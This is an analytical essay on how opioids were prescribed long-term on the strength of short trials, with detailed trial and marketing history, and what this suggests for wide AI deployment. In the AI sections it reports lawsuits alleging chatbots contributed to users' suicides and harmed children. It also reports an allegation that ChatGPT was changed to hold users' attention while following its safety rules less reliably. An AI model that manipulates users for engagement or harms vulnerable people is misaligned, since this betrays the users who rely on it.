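# Opioid prescribing before long-term evidence, and what it suggests for deploying AI systems widely

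## Opioids, long-term evidence and wide AI deployment

Opioids are painkillers such as morphine, codeine, oxycodone and fentanyl. Doctors have long used them for severe, short-lived pain and for the pain of dying patients. From the 1990s, doctors in the United States and Canada also prescribed them very widely for back pain, arthritis and other pain that lasts for years, although trials had rarely followed anyone beyond twelve weeks. Addiction and overdose deaths rose, and results from large studies of long-term use came only after prescribing had peaked.

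AI companies are now deploying general-purpose systems to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody has had time to observe the long-term effects. Is the history of opioid prescribing a precedent for this?

New technologies are normally used widely before their long-run effects are known, so that sequence alone doesn't show that AI deployment resembles opioid prescribing. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that unintended side effects are often hard to predict until a technology has spread, with social networking as the prime example. Many products spread this way and did far less damage than opioids. The comparison therefore needs a more specific similarity, such as short-run results being used in place of long-run ones, or harms that stay hard to see while use grows.

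### What opioids do, and what "long-term" means

Opioids attach to receptors on nerve cells in the brain, spinal cord and gut. They dull pain and can produce euphoria. They also cause constipation and slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. After surgery or a broken leg, the benefits usually outweigh the harms. With longer use the body adapts, and three different things can follow.

Tolerance means the patient needs a rising dose to get the same relief. Physical dependence means stopping the drug brings on withdrawal symptoms. Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm, and a patient can be dependent for years without being addicted. *Assessment and Treatment of Abuse Risk in Opioid Prescribing for Chronic Pain* describes tolerance and dependence as typical of patients who take opioids for chronic pain, and as unrelated to true addiction.

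Opioids can also make some people more sensitive to pain, an effect called hyperalgesia. According to *Tramadol/Paracetamol Fixed-Dose Combination for Chronic Pain Management in Family Practice*, hyperalgesia looks like tolerance, but a tolerant patient may need a careful increase in dose, while a patient with hyperalgesia should come off the drug gradually. When a patient reports worse pain in the eighth month, it is therefore hard for the doctor to tell whether the cause is tolerance, hyperalgesia or a worsening of the underlying condition.

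*CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, classifies pain as acute if it lasts less than a month, subacute if it lasts one to three months, and chronic if it lasts longer. Long-term opioid therapy means taking opioids on most days for more than three months.

The three-month line is a convention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) acknowledges that no definition of long-term use is universally accepted. Two large studies that it required manufacturers to conduct included new long-term users who had taken opioids on at least 70 of the previous 90 days. The share of new patients who become long-term users depends a good deal on the definition and population. *A national cohort study of long-term opioid prescription* cites a review in which this share ranged from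 0.2% to 35.8%. Long-term use also covers both patients in their fourth month of treatment and patients in their tenth year, and a doctor may learn little about one group from evidence about the other.

Addiction is even harder to count. The clinical diagnosis is opioid use disorder, which requires at least two of eleven criteria within a year. The criteria in the same CDC guideline include taking more opioids than intended, failing to cut down, and craving. In the FDA's studies, meeting four or more criteria for prescription opioids counted as moderate to severe disorder, the form most people would call addiction.

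The measured rate of opioid use disorder among patients who take opioids for pain depends on which symptoms researchers count. Among patients starting extended-release opioids (pills or patches that release the drug slowly), 5.8% developed a moderate-to-severe disorder within twelve months by the standard criteria. When researchers counted a symptom only if it arose from using opioids for reasons other than pain, the figure for the same patients was 1.4%.

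### How a drug reaches patients

A company has to test a new medicine in people in phases before selling it. Phase 1 trials give it to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands, and usually assign them at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. The company then submits the results to the FDA, which can refuse approval. Health Canada, the federal health department, does the same job in Canada.

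Review before sale is important because, as the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, explains, it makes the manufacturer show that a drug is safe. Without it, the public or an enforcement agency would have to find the harm after it happened.

Regulators approve a drug for a particular use in particular patients. This is the drug's indication, and it appears on the label with the doses and warnings. The wording can be broad. If a label sets no limit on duration, a doctor can follow it exactly and still prescribe the drug for years based on a trial that lasted weeks. Doctors may also prescribe "off-label", for uses that the regulator never assessed. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), which looks to medicine for lessons about testing AI, calls unexpected side effects and off-label use nearly impossible to anticipate before release.

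Much of drug regulation therefore happens after approval. Until 2007 the FDA dealt with opioid problems mainly through label changes and letters to companies about misleading advertising. That year Congress passed a law that let the agency order safety studies of drugs already on sale (postmarketing requirements) and make companies run a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The 2012 REMS for extended-release opioids required companies to offer prescribers free training. Canada passed its equivalent law, commonly called Vanessa's Law, in 2014. It lets the health minister order recalls, label changes and further studies.

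Unlike a trial before release, a postmarketing study generally takes place while the company continues to sell the drug.

### The opioid record in outline

Before 1990, US doctors used opioids sparingly for chronic pain unrelated to cancer (Kenan et al., 2012). The FDA approved extended-release morphine in 1987, a fentanyl patch in 1990 and OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's extended-release oxycodone, in 1995. OxyContin reached Canada in 1996. Reports of misuse and overdose increased from the late 1990s. A version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and inject arrived in the United States in 2010 and in Canada in 2012, when US prescribing peaked. In 2013, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the risks of long-term use. Canada issued a stricter national prescribing guideline in 2017. The manufacturers completed one of the two main US studies in 2021 and delivered the final reports of the other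 in January 2023. In 2025, thirty years after approving OxyContin, the FDA ordered new warnings about long-term use on all opioid painkillers, told companies to remove wording that readers could take as support for indefinite treatment, and announced that it had required another randomised trial of long-term benefits and risks.

US pharmacies dispensed about 112 million opioid prescriptions in 1992 and 263 million in 2012, by the FDA's estimate. By 2023 the total had fallen to 127 million, which is fewer per person than in 1992.

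Extended-release products such as OxyContin, which dominates most accounts of this story, made up only 8.7% of opioid prescriptions at the peak. But in 2013 each one contained, on average, about five times as much drug as an ordinary opioid prescription, measured in equivalent doses of morphine. Together, these figures imply that extended-release products supplied roughly a third of all the opioid dispensed.

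*Prescription Opioid Analgesic Use Among Adults* (Frenk, Porter and Paulozzi, 2015) used a national health survey to estimate the share of US adults who had taken a prescription opioid in the past 30 days. That share rose from 5.0% in 1999–2002 to 6.9% in 2003–2006, then stayed there until 2012. Dispensing kept climbing over those later years, which suggests that much of the late growth came from heavier prescribing to a fairly stable share of the population. The share of users taking an opioid more potent than morphine also rose, from 17% in 1999–2002 to 37% in 2011–2012.

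### AI deployment in late 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached a million users five days after its launch in November 2022, according to United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites OpenAI's 2025 announcement that it had passed 800 million weekly users. By comparison, US opioid prescribing took twenty years to slightly more than double.

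The product also keeps changing, as leading companies release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) every few months. By the end of a five-year study of one model's users, the company that made the model would have replaced it many times.

The way people use these systems is also changing. Chatbots answer questions, while agents take a goal and work through the steps on their own. The best agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents have also moved into mass-market products. OpenAI began rolling out a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

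No US law requires a general-purpose AI system to pass a government review before release. Some software sold for medical diagnosis needs FDA clearance, but a general chatbot doesn't. Yet about 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). A chatbot has no equivalent of a drug's indication. It comes with terms of use, but nobody has had to show that it works for a stated purpose in a stated group of people, so there is no tested use to depart from.

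State laws stop short of requiring approval. Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, points out that California and New York make companies disclose what their frontier models can do but give regulators no power to pause a model's deployment or demand mitigations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the federal government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

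Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues in a piece on AI companions that the United States built a comprehensive system for checking drugs and medical devices before sale, but left information technology unregulated or waited to see what would happen.

### Effects on people and the behaviour of the systems

Discussions of AI's long-run effects tend to conflate two questions. The first is how AI use affects people, including whether someone who uses a chatbot every day for three years ends up reasoning, working and getting on with others better or worse than they otherwise would have, and what happens to schools and workplaces when nearly everyone does the same. This closely parallels the question about long-term opioid therapy, because both concern a person's condition after years of exposure to a product. Researchers would study it in much the same way, with longitudinal studies that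 measure the same people repeatedly.

The other question is how the AI systems themselves behave over long use. An agent may do well in an afternoon's test, but its maker still has to ask whether it will do well after weeks of continuous work, with a long memory of earlier tasks and other agents to deal with. Opioids offer no real parallel here, because oxycodone's chemistry stays the same over ten years of treatment while the patient changes.

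With AI, both can change, sometimes without the user knowing. The Star reports that Jain, while urging the parents of a dead ChatGPT user to sue OpenAI, told them that, over the months their son was using the chatbot, the company had changed it in ways that held users' attention better but made it follow its safety rules less reliably. This is an allegation in a legal dispute, but if it is right, a test of the chatbot at the start of that period would have been a poor guide to the version he was using at the end.

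So the history of opioid prescribing is mainly relevant to how AI systems affect people. It supports only a looser warning about how the systems themselves behave, which is that good behaviour in a short test may not last.

### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have compared opioids with AI, and those who have mostly focus on lawsuits or warning labels. Some criticism of fast release doesn't use the comparison. The United Nations University article, for example, argues that companies should have introduced generative AI in phases, starting with lower-risk uses, and never mentions opioids. Writers more readily compare AI with other industries. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment are already here* uses cigarettes. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the states' October 2026 suits as a continuation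 of legal action that began with social media and Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The Washington Examiner's *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* mentions opioids briefly, after tobacco, as a case where families were harmed before the courts acted.

The fullest explicit comparison is Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), by the litigator Hayden Miller. Miller thinks wrongful-death suits over chatbots could grow as the opioid suits did, from scattered claims that looked weak in 2012 to 64 consolidated cases in 2017 and more than 3,000 since. This forecast about liability might come true even if the evidence on AI is nothing like the evidence on opioids. Miller doesn't discuss what the drug trials measured, or for how long.

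## How twelve-week trials came to support years of opioid use

In 1996, doctors had very little evidence about whether a patient with a bad back could safely take oxycodone for ten years. Hospital and clinic researchers had published a few reports, and drug companies had run short trials to win approval. Nobody had followed chronic pain patients for years and compared those on opioids with similar patients who weren't.

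### A five-sentence letter

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", narcotics being an older name for opioids. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one opioid, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000.

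The figure may be roughly right for a hospital ward, but it includes patients who got a single dose. The letter gives no doses, lengths of treatment or definition of addiction. Jick later said that the study hadn't followed anyone after discharge, so it couldn't have detected a patient who went home with a prescription and became addicted in the fourth month. Porter and Jick may have missed cases on the wards too. David Juurlink, a doctor and researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases were very limited in 1980.

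Juurlink co-wrote a short study of how the letter was later cited, *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017). It found 608 publications that had cited the letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each of the 608 publications had described the findings. In 439 of them (72%), the letter was cited as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. That is close to the letter's own title, so it isn't always a distortion. More damagingly, 491 (81%) didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, so a reader would naturally take the finding to cover people with prescriptions at home. Some went much further, including one, quoted by CBS News, which said that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally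 at no risk for addiction".

Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think the letter alone probably had no profound effect on care. Citation counts can't settle the matter, because they don't show what persuaded doctors to prescribe. Still, citations rose sharply after OxyContin's launch, and the companies plainly thought the letter useful. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents released through opioid lawsuits and found a template that Purdue gave its sales staff for answering doctors who were worried about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken opioids. Jick told WNYC,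 in *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, that none of the nearly 400 papers his group had published on drug safety had ever got into "such a bizarre and unhealthy situation".

### Thirty-eight patients

Porter and Jick's letter was about addiction. The early source for the claim that long-term opioid therapy works was Portenoy and Foley's *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), which reviewed the cases of 38 patients taking opioids for pain not caused by cancer. Half had taken them for at least four years, and six for more than seven years.

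Twenty-four of the 38 patients described their relief as adequate, or as partial but acceptable, and the other 14 said it was inadequate. Few made substantial gains in work or social life that Portenoy and Foley could attribute to the drugs. Treatment became difficult to manage in two patients, both with a history of drug abuse. Portenoy and Foley concluded that, for patients with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse, opioids "can be a safe, salutary and more humane alternative" to surgery or no treatment.

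This conclusion is hedged, and the patients had taken opioids for years, unlike those in any trial of the time. But the series had no comparison group. It also looked only at people who were still on the drugs, so anyone who had tried opioids and stopped, or come to serious harm, was unlikely to be included. And 38 patients are too few to show much about addiction. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event happens to none of *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if none of the 38 had become addicted, the true rate could therefore have been as high as about 8%.

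Two-thirds of the patients took the equivalent of less than 20 mg of morphine a day, and only four took more than 40 mg. Doctors later often prescribed much higher doses.

Portenoy and Foley's series was also cited long after its publication, with more than 500 citations according to *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* (2022). Gupta and colleagues list it as one of two articles that the industry used to support the claim that opioids work for chronic non-cancer pain. They also describe an amendment to the FDA application for Roxicodone, an immediate-release oxycodone tablet. Its reference list included both the series and Porter and Jick's letter, but the application didn't discuss either.

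### What the FDA had when it approved OxyContin

Purdue Pharma (2019) has defended the 1995 approval by pointing to 24 studies involving more than 700 patients. Fourteen were pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how the body absorbs and clears a drug. Purdue describes six of the others as well-controlled clinical studies, and says that approval usually takes only two. But the head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs told a Senate committee that the approval was based on two clinical trials (*Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.*, 2002).

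Neither account includes the length of the trials. The best source for that is the label as revised in 2001, the FDA's *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert*. Its clinical trials section describes a single study, a two-week comparison of OxyContin with placebo in 133 patients with chronic, moderate to severe pain. Elsewhere the label describes a single-dose test in 182 patients. In the two-week study, 20 mg twice a day reduced pain more than placebo did, but 10 mg twice a day didn't. By the usual conversion, the dose that worked equals about 60 mg of morphine a day. At least 34 of Portenoy and Foley's 38 patients were taking less than that.

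Even "twelve weeks" overstates the length of the trials behind the best-known product in this history. Its original indication was for moderate to severe pain in patients who needed an opioid "for more than a few days", which set a minimum length of treatment but no maximum.

The original label also stated that delayed absorption, as provided by OxyContin, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning how likely people are to misuse it for its effects on the mind. The reasoning was that slow-release oxycodone gives no sudden high. According to Jenkins, the FDA also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had been on the market for years without significant reports of abuse. The agency knew that someone could crush an OxyContin tablet and inject it, with possibly fatal results, and the label warned against this. Jenkins said that no one, including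 the FDA, had expected crushing to become widespread.

The inference from MS Contin was weak, though not foolish. Doctors had used MS Contin mainly for cancer pain, and a product's record in one group of patients is poor evidence about what will happen when far more people have it in their homes. Jenkins doesn't mention any study by the FDA or Purdue that tested whether people were less inclined to abuse OxyContin than ordinary oxycodone. The 2001 label dropped the sentence and carried a boxed warning that OxyContin's abuse liability was "similar to morphine". By then Purdue's sales force had used the earlier wording to promote the drug for more than five years.

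Later products had to meet a somewhat higher standard. According to the FDA, phase 3 trials of opioids have typically lasted 12 weeks, followed by an extension of 6 to 12 months in which every patient takes the drug and knows it. The extension can reveal side effects, but without a comparison group it can't show that the drug is still working.

In 2020, Heyward and colleagues published a review of the evidence behind the opioids the FDA approved between 1997 and 2018. They found 48 applications, mostly for new forms of old drugs. Thirty-nine were for chronic pain, and only 21 of those had at least one pivotal trial, meaning a trial designed to supply the main evidence for approval. The median length of these 28 trials was twelve weeks.

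### Inside an enriched-enrolment trial

Many of these were enriched-enrolment trials, and their results are easy to misread. Purdue's trial of Hysingla, a once-daily hydrocodone tablet, was typical. It recruited people with low back pain who still rated their pain at 5 or more out of 10 on their current medicines. On average they had been in pain for ten years.

All the patients stopped their existing pain medicines and took hydrocodone, knowing what it was, for up to 45 days while doctors adjusted the dose. To get to the next stage, a patient had to stay on one dose for about a week and then report, three days in a row, pain of 4 or less that was also at least two points below the starting level. Of the 905 people who started, 10% dropped out because of side effects, 7% didn't qualify, 5% got too little relief, 5% chose to leave, and others left for other reasons.

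That left 588 patients, or 65%. The investigators randomly assigned 296 of them to stay on hydrocodone and 292 to switch to an identical-looking placebo. They secretly lowered the placebo group's hydrocodone dose over two weeks to limit withdrawal. Both groups could take a little ordinary oxycodone if they needed it. The investigators compared pain scores at week 12.

During the first stage, average pain among the successful patients had fallen from above 7 to below 3. After randomisation it rose in both groups, but more in the placebo group. At week 12 the gap between them was 0.53 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with before the trial, pain had fallen by at least 30% in 65% of the hydrocodone group and 53% of the placebo group. It had fallen by at least 50% in 48% of the hydrocodone group and 39% of the placebo group. The two groups didn't differ significantly on sleep disturbance,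 disability or most measures of general health.

This is good evidence that people who have done well on hydrocodone for a few weeks will, on average, have somewhat less pain over the next twelve weeks if they stay on it than if they switch to placebo. But it doesn't show how likely the drug is to help a patient who hasn't started it, which is what that patient wants to know.

Only 65% of the people who started the drug were randomised, and 65% of those who then stayed on it had the 30% improvement at week 12. If we assume that everyone who left early got no lasting benefit, about 42 in 100 starters would end up with that improvement. The same calculation for the placebo group gives 34. By this rough estimate, continuing the drug made the difference for about 8 in 100 starters. The trial can't show the true effect of starting versus never starting, because nobody was randomised at the start.

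This design can distort the result in either direction. People who have spent weeks on an opioid may notice when it stops, and withdrawal can be painful, so switching to placebo might make that group look worse. In this trial, doctors recorded withdrawal as an adverse event in about 1% of the placebo group, though a fifth scored 10 or more on a withdrawal questionnaire in the first two weeks. The difference in pain between the groups lasted until week 12, so early withdrawal probably doesn't explain all of it. Purdue's investigators argued that the design may instead show a smaller effect than a conventional trial, because everyone's pain is under control at randomisation.

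Side effects are a clearer problem because patients who can't tolerate the drug leave before the comparison begins. The side-effect rate from the randomised stage therefore underestimates the rate among people just starting the drug, and such a trial doesn't show that the drug is about as tolerable as placebo.

Hysingla's results were on the low side for this kind of trial. *Efficacy of opioids versus placebo in chronic pain* (Meske, Lawal and colleagues, 2018) pooled 15 enriched-enrolment trials and found that 63% of patients who started the opioid reached randomisation. The average effect on pain was 0.42 standard deviations, or about one point on the ten-point scale if scores vary as much as Purdue assumed when it planned the Hysingla trial. About 17 more randomised patients in 100 had a 30% improvement on the opioid than on placebo, which is roughly 10 in 100 starters by the same crude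 arithmetic. Only five of the 15 trials reported function, and they showed minor benefits for physical function and no effect on mental function.

Meske and colleagues think the design resembles good practice, where a doctor tries the drug and stops it early if it fails or the patient can't tolerate it. That is a fair defence as long as doctors do stop it. The trial had a written rule for taking patients off the drug within 45 days if treatment was unsuccessful, but an ordinary prescription has no such rule.

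### The search for longer evidence

By the early 2010s, opioid prescribing had been rising for two decades, long enough for researchers to look for long-term results. *The effectiveness and risks of long-term opioid therapy for chronic pain* (Chou et al., 2015), a review for a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, covered the literature up to August 2014. It found no studies that compared opioids with no opioids and reported on pain, function, quality of life, abuse or addiction after more than a year, and no placebo-controlled trial met its criteria.

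Chou and colleagues did find evidence of harm in observational studies. Patients on long-term opioid therapy had more overdoses, opioid abuse, fractures and heart attacks, and for some of these harms the risk rose with the dose. Such studies can mislead because patients on high doses may be sicker to begin with, and there were only a few studies of each harm. Chou and colleagues judged that the evidence was insufficient to show whether long-term therapy works, but that it supported a dose-dependent risk of serious harm.

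The federal agency that paid for the review later updated it and added studies of shorter treatment. AHRQ's *Opioid Treatments for Chronic Pain* (2022) reports small short-term benefits over placebo and no apparent advantage over other treatments. Evidence on benefits beyond the short term was still "very limited".

Longer trials were lacking partly because they are hard to run. In eight approval trials that the FDA examined, an average of 66% of patients on opioids and 62% on placebo completed the twelve weeks after randomisation. The agency fears that so many people would drop out of a year-long conventional placebo trial that nobody could interpret the result. *The individual and societal burden of chronic pain in Europe* cites the only published placebo-controlled, double-blind opioid trial that had lasted as long as six months. Patients on placebo dropped out early, and the drug's obvious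 effects made it hard to stop people guessing who was taking it. In 2013 the FDA ordered manufacturers to run a year-long trial, which ended early because too few patients enrolled.

One way round this is to give the comparison group a real treatment, as Erin Krebs and colleagues did in the SPACE trial, published in 2018. They recruited 240 patients from Veterans Affairs clinics in Minnesota whose chronic back pain, or pain from hip or knee arthritis, was still moderate to severe despite painkillers. They assigned half to opioids, starting with immediate-release drugs such as morphine and oxycodone, and half to non-opioid medicines, starting with paracetamol and anti-inflammatory drugs. In both groups, clinicians changed drugs and doses over the year to suit the patient.

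After twelve months, the two groups did almost equally well on the main outcome, how much pain interfered with daily life. On a scale from 0 to 10, the opioid group averaged 3.4 and the other group 3.3. Pain itself was slightly worse in the opioid group, at 4.0 against 3.5, and that group had more side effects from its medicines. Of the 240 patients, 234 completed the trial.

SPACE is the best direct evidence on a full year of treatment, but it has limits. The patients knew what they were taking, which could have affected how they rated their pain. They were veterans, and 87% were men. Krebs and colleagues excluded people who were already on long-term opioid therapy, so the trial doesn't show how to treat a patient in the tenth year. The non-opioid group could also get tramadol, a weak opioid, if other drugs failed. Without a placebo group, the trial can't show how much either treatment achieved,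 and it was far too small to measure overdose. It does undercut the belief that opioids are the stronger option, to be kept for when other painkillers haven't worked. These patients' earlier painkillers hadn't worked, and opioids did no better than a more careful attempt with other drugs.

People sometimes cite the Australian OPAL trial, published in 2023, alongside SPACE. In OPAL, 347 patients with back or neck pain received either oxycodone (combined with naloxone to prevent constipation) or placebo for up to six weeks, and pain at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. But these patients had acute or subacute pain, which had lasted no more than twelve weeks, so the trial isn't evidence about long-term therapy, though it is a reason to doubt that opioids help with recent back or neck pain.

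### The pain specialists' reply

Some pain specialists think that the reviewers held opioids to a standard that no pain treatment meets. Tayeb, Barreiro and colleagues (2016), in *Durations of Opioid, Nonopioid Drug, and Behavioral Clinical Trials for Chronic Pain*, went back to the studies that the federal review had thrown out for being too short. After removing those that didn't test whether opioids worked, they were left with 148, covering 45,504 patients. They compared these with trials of other treatments for chronic pain:

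| Treatment | Number of studies | Median length of treatment (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids (left out of the federal review as too short) | 148 | 28 |
| Opioids (in Cochrane reviews) | 101 | 52.5 |
| Anticonvulsants | 108 | 56 |
| Antidepressants | 141 | 56 |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | 102 | 28 |
| Behavioural treatments | 269 | 56 |

Nearly all the trials lasted twelve weeks or less. A doctor who switches a patient from opioids to an anticonvulsant because opioids lack long-term evidence is prescribing a drug with no better long-term evidence. Meske and colleagues add that the FDA also accepts three-month trials for asthma, depression and several other chronic conditions.

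I find this convincing as a complaint about double standards in judging benefit.

It works less well as a defence of prescribing, because the treatments differ in how much harm they can do if the guess about their long-term effects is wrong. Anti-inflammatory drugs can cause bleeding and heart problems, but opioids carry a risk of addiction and fatal overdose that rises with the dose. A doctor should want more evidence of benefit before continuing a more dangerous drug for years.

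The specialists are also right that a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Chou and colleagues found the evidence insufficient, which leaves open the possibility that some patients do well for years. Huber, Robinson and colleagues (2016), in *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?*, accept that nobody has established long-term safety or effectiveness, but report that many people on low doses seem to keep good pain control and keep up their work and social lives. *“One Size Fits All” Doesn’t Fit* (2017) cites a database of patients with nerve pain in which 17.9% had at least a 30% reduction in pain on opioids and found that it interfered less with their lives.

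Without a comparison group, it is impossible to know how many of those patients would have improved anyway. But an average can hide a minority who benefit a lot, and neither SPACE nor the twelve-week trials have ruled out such a group. A doctor who stops opioids for a patient already stable on them, because the average benefit is small, may be taking the drug from someone it helps.

The same article is less persuasive on addiction. It cites a review of 26 long-term studies, with 4,893 patients, in which only 0.27% showed signs of addiction. Some of those studies didn't report whether addiction occurred, and as with Porter and Jick's hospital records, a low count is weak evidence if nobody was looking closely. The review's conclusion also applies to carefully selected patients with no history of addiction. Even the stricter count of opioid use disorder among patients starting extended-release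 opioids was 1.4% within a year, about five times as high.

### Reading weeks as years

Patients on long-term opioid therapy want to know whether they will be living better in the third year. Trials use pain at week 12 as a surrogate for that because it is quick to measure.

Doctors have reason to care about a surrogate when longer trials have linked it to patients' health. Companies test blood-pressure drugs in short trials too, but other researchers have shown in trials lasting years that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Nobody had done the equivalent work for opioids, and there was good reason to expect trouble, since tolerance can reduce the relief while dependence makes it harder to stop. A school would be making the same kind of unsupported inference if it took an AI model's benchmark score as proof of what its pupils would learn over three years.

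Everyday experience didn't correct the mistake, because dependence can make a drug look effective. Suppose a patient who has taken oxycodone for two years misses a day and feels terrible. Both patient and doctor will probably conclude that the drug is still controlling the pain. They may be right, but withdrawal would look much the same. Either way, a doctor who saw this in many patients would grow more confident in long-term prescribing.

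## How marketing, medical guidance and software raised US prescribing

In the mid-1990s, few doctors had kept patients with arthritis or back pain on strong opioids for years. Purdue's sales staff, pain specialists and the body that accredits US hospitals all helped change that. It is hard to separate their effects because they acted in the same years and Purdue gave money to several of the others.

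### Sales visits, bonuses and coupons

Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996 with 318 sales representatives, and Abbott Laboratories supplied at least 300 more to cover hospitals and pain clinics. By 2000 Purdue had 671 representatives of its own. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003) that each Purdue representative kept a list of 105 to 140 doctors and made about 35 visits a week, enough to see everyone on the list every three or four weeks. Together the lists covered up to 44,500 doctors in 1996 and up to 94,000 in 2000.

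Purdue had detailed data on what individual doctors prescribed. It used the data to send representatives to doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, and to primary care doctors who might start. A doctor who responded by prescribing more became a better target for the next visit. The same data could have helped Purdue find doctors whose prescribing looked dangerous, but according to GAO, the company began using it that way only in October 2002.

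Until 2001, sales representatives told doctors that OxyContin was the drug "to start with and to stay with". They meant that doctors should choose it over short-acting pills such as Percocet and keep prescribing it, although the one chronic pain study on its label had lasted two weeks. The representatives also presented taking a pill twice a day as the easy way to treat pain and taking pills more often as the hard way.

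The twelve-hour schedule mattered so much to OxyContin's sales that it affected doses. When some doctors began prescribing the drug more often than every 12 hours, Purdue called its sales force to special seminars. Documents in the Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin Files* show that officials feared frequent dosing would hurt business. *From Opioid Pain Management to Opioid Crisis in the USA* describes advice to give patients still in pain a stronger pill instead. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) quotes Massachusetts's lawsuit, in which Purdue's business plans describe OxyContin as "promotional sensitive, specifically with the higher doses". The sales force's success in promoting higher doses was dangerous because the risk of overdose rises with the dose.

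Purdue's sales representatives had strong reasons to keep sales growing. In 2001 their average salary was $55,000 and their average bonus $71,500, with the highest bonus close to $240,000. Purdue raised sales quotas as sales rose, so a representative had to sell more each year to earn the same bonus. The company estimated that total bonuses tied to OxyContin rose from about $1 million in 1996 to $40 million in 2001. That year it limited how much a representative could earn from one doctor's growing prescriptions, after a federal prosecutor raised the possibility that a bonus could depend on a single prescriber. Moore's *Revised Budget Presentation* (2001), an internal Purdue document that later became a trial exhibit, lists abuse, diversion and lawsuits as "significant distractions" for sales.

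Purdue also paid doctors to persuade other doctors. In OxyContin's first five years it held more than 40 conferences, usually at resorts, and covered the costs of over 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses. It recruited speakers from among them to talk to colleagues at hospitals and local meetings. Purdue told GAO that fewer than 1% of the doctors its representatives visited attended in any year. That is a fair point about the conferences, but it leaves out the audiences the trained speakers later addressed. *Harmful Marketing* adds that Purdue preferred speakers who were doctors with a record of opioid research, whom audiences would be more inclined to trust.

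In 1998 and 1999 each Purdue representative had 25 starter coupons to give to doctors, which was a new practice for the company. Each coupon was good for a free 30-day supply of OxyContin, and later ones covered seven days. A month is long enough for a patient to become physically dependent, so some people probably felt worse when the free supply ran out. But the coupons can't explain much of the growth in prescriptions, because patients redeemed only about 34,000 in all, while pharmacies filled 5.9 million OxyContin prescriptions in 2000 alone.

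*The marketing of OxyContin®* (2019) argues that the FDA failed to protect the public from deceptive marketing. The agency had little capacity to police drug promotion. In 2001 it received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material for all drugs, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions for overseeing drug advertising. Companies had to submit material when they first used it, but generally didn't need approval. Purdue gave doctors 15,000 copies of a 1998 video without submitting it to the FDA. In the video, a doctor said that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. Purdue submitted a revised version in February 2001, but the FDA didn't review it until October 2002, after GAO had asked about it. By then Purdue had stopped distributing it.

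OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, prescriptions for non-cancer pain grew about ninefold, while those for cancer pain grew about fourfold. By 2003 nearly half of the doctors prescribing OxyContin worked in primary care.

These figures don't show how much of the growth the sales visits caused, because companies also hire more representatives when a product sells well. Competing products followed the same trend. The non-cancer share of prescriptions for Duragesic, a fentanyl patch from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, rose from 46% to 72% between 1997 and 2002. US pharmacies were already dispensing 112 million opioid prescriptions a year in 1992, so even 7.2 million OxyContin prescriptions would have been at most about 6% of the market. Either Purdue's promotion was changing how doctors prescribed other companies' opioids,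 or something else was moving prescribing in the same direction.

### Pain specialists and hospital standards

Opioid prescribing rose partly because doctors had been leaving serious pain untreated, and the medical profession was trying to fix this. In 1986 the World Health Organization determined that doctors could relieve most cancer pain. It recommended a treatment "ladder" that started with drugs such as aspirin and went up through codeine to morphine. A US federal agency issued guidelines on acute pain in 1992 and cancer pain in 1994. This advice was sound for those patients. But doctors gradually applied the ladder to other kinds of chronic pain, as *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* recounts, and a patient with a bad back may need treatment for decades.

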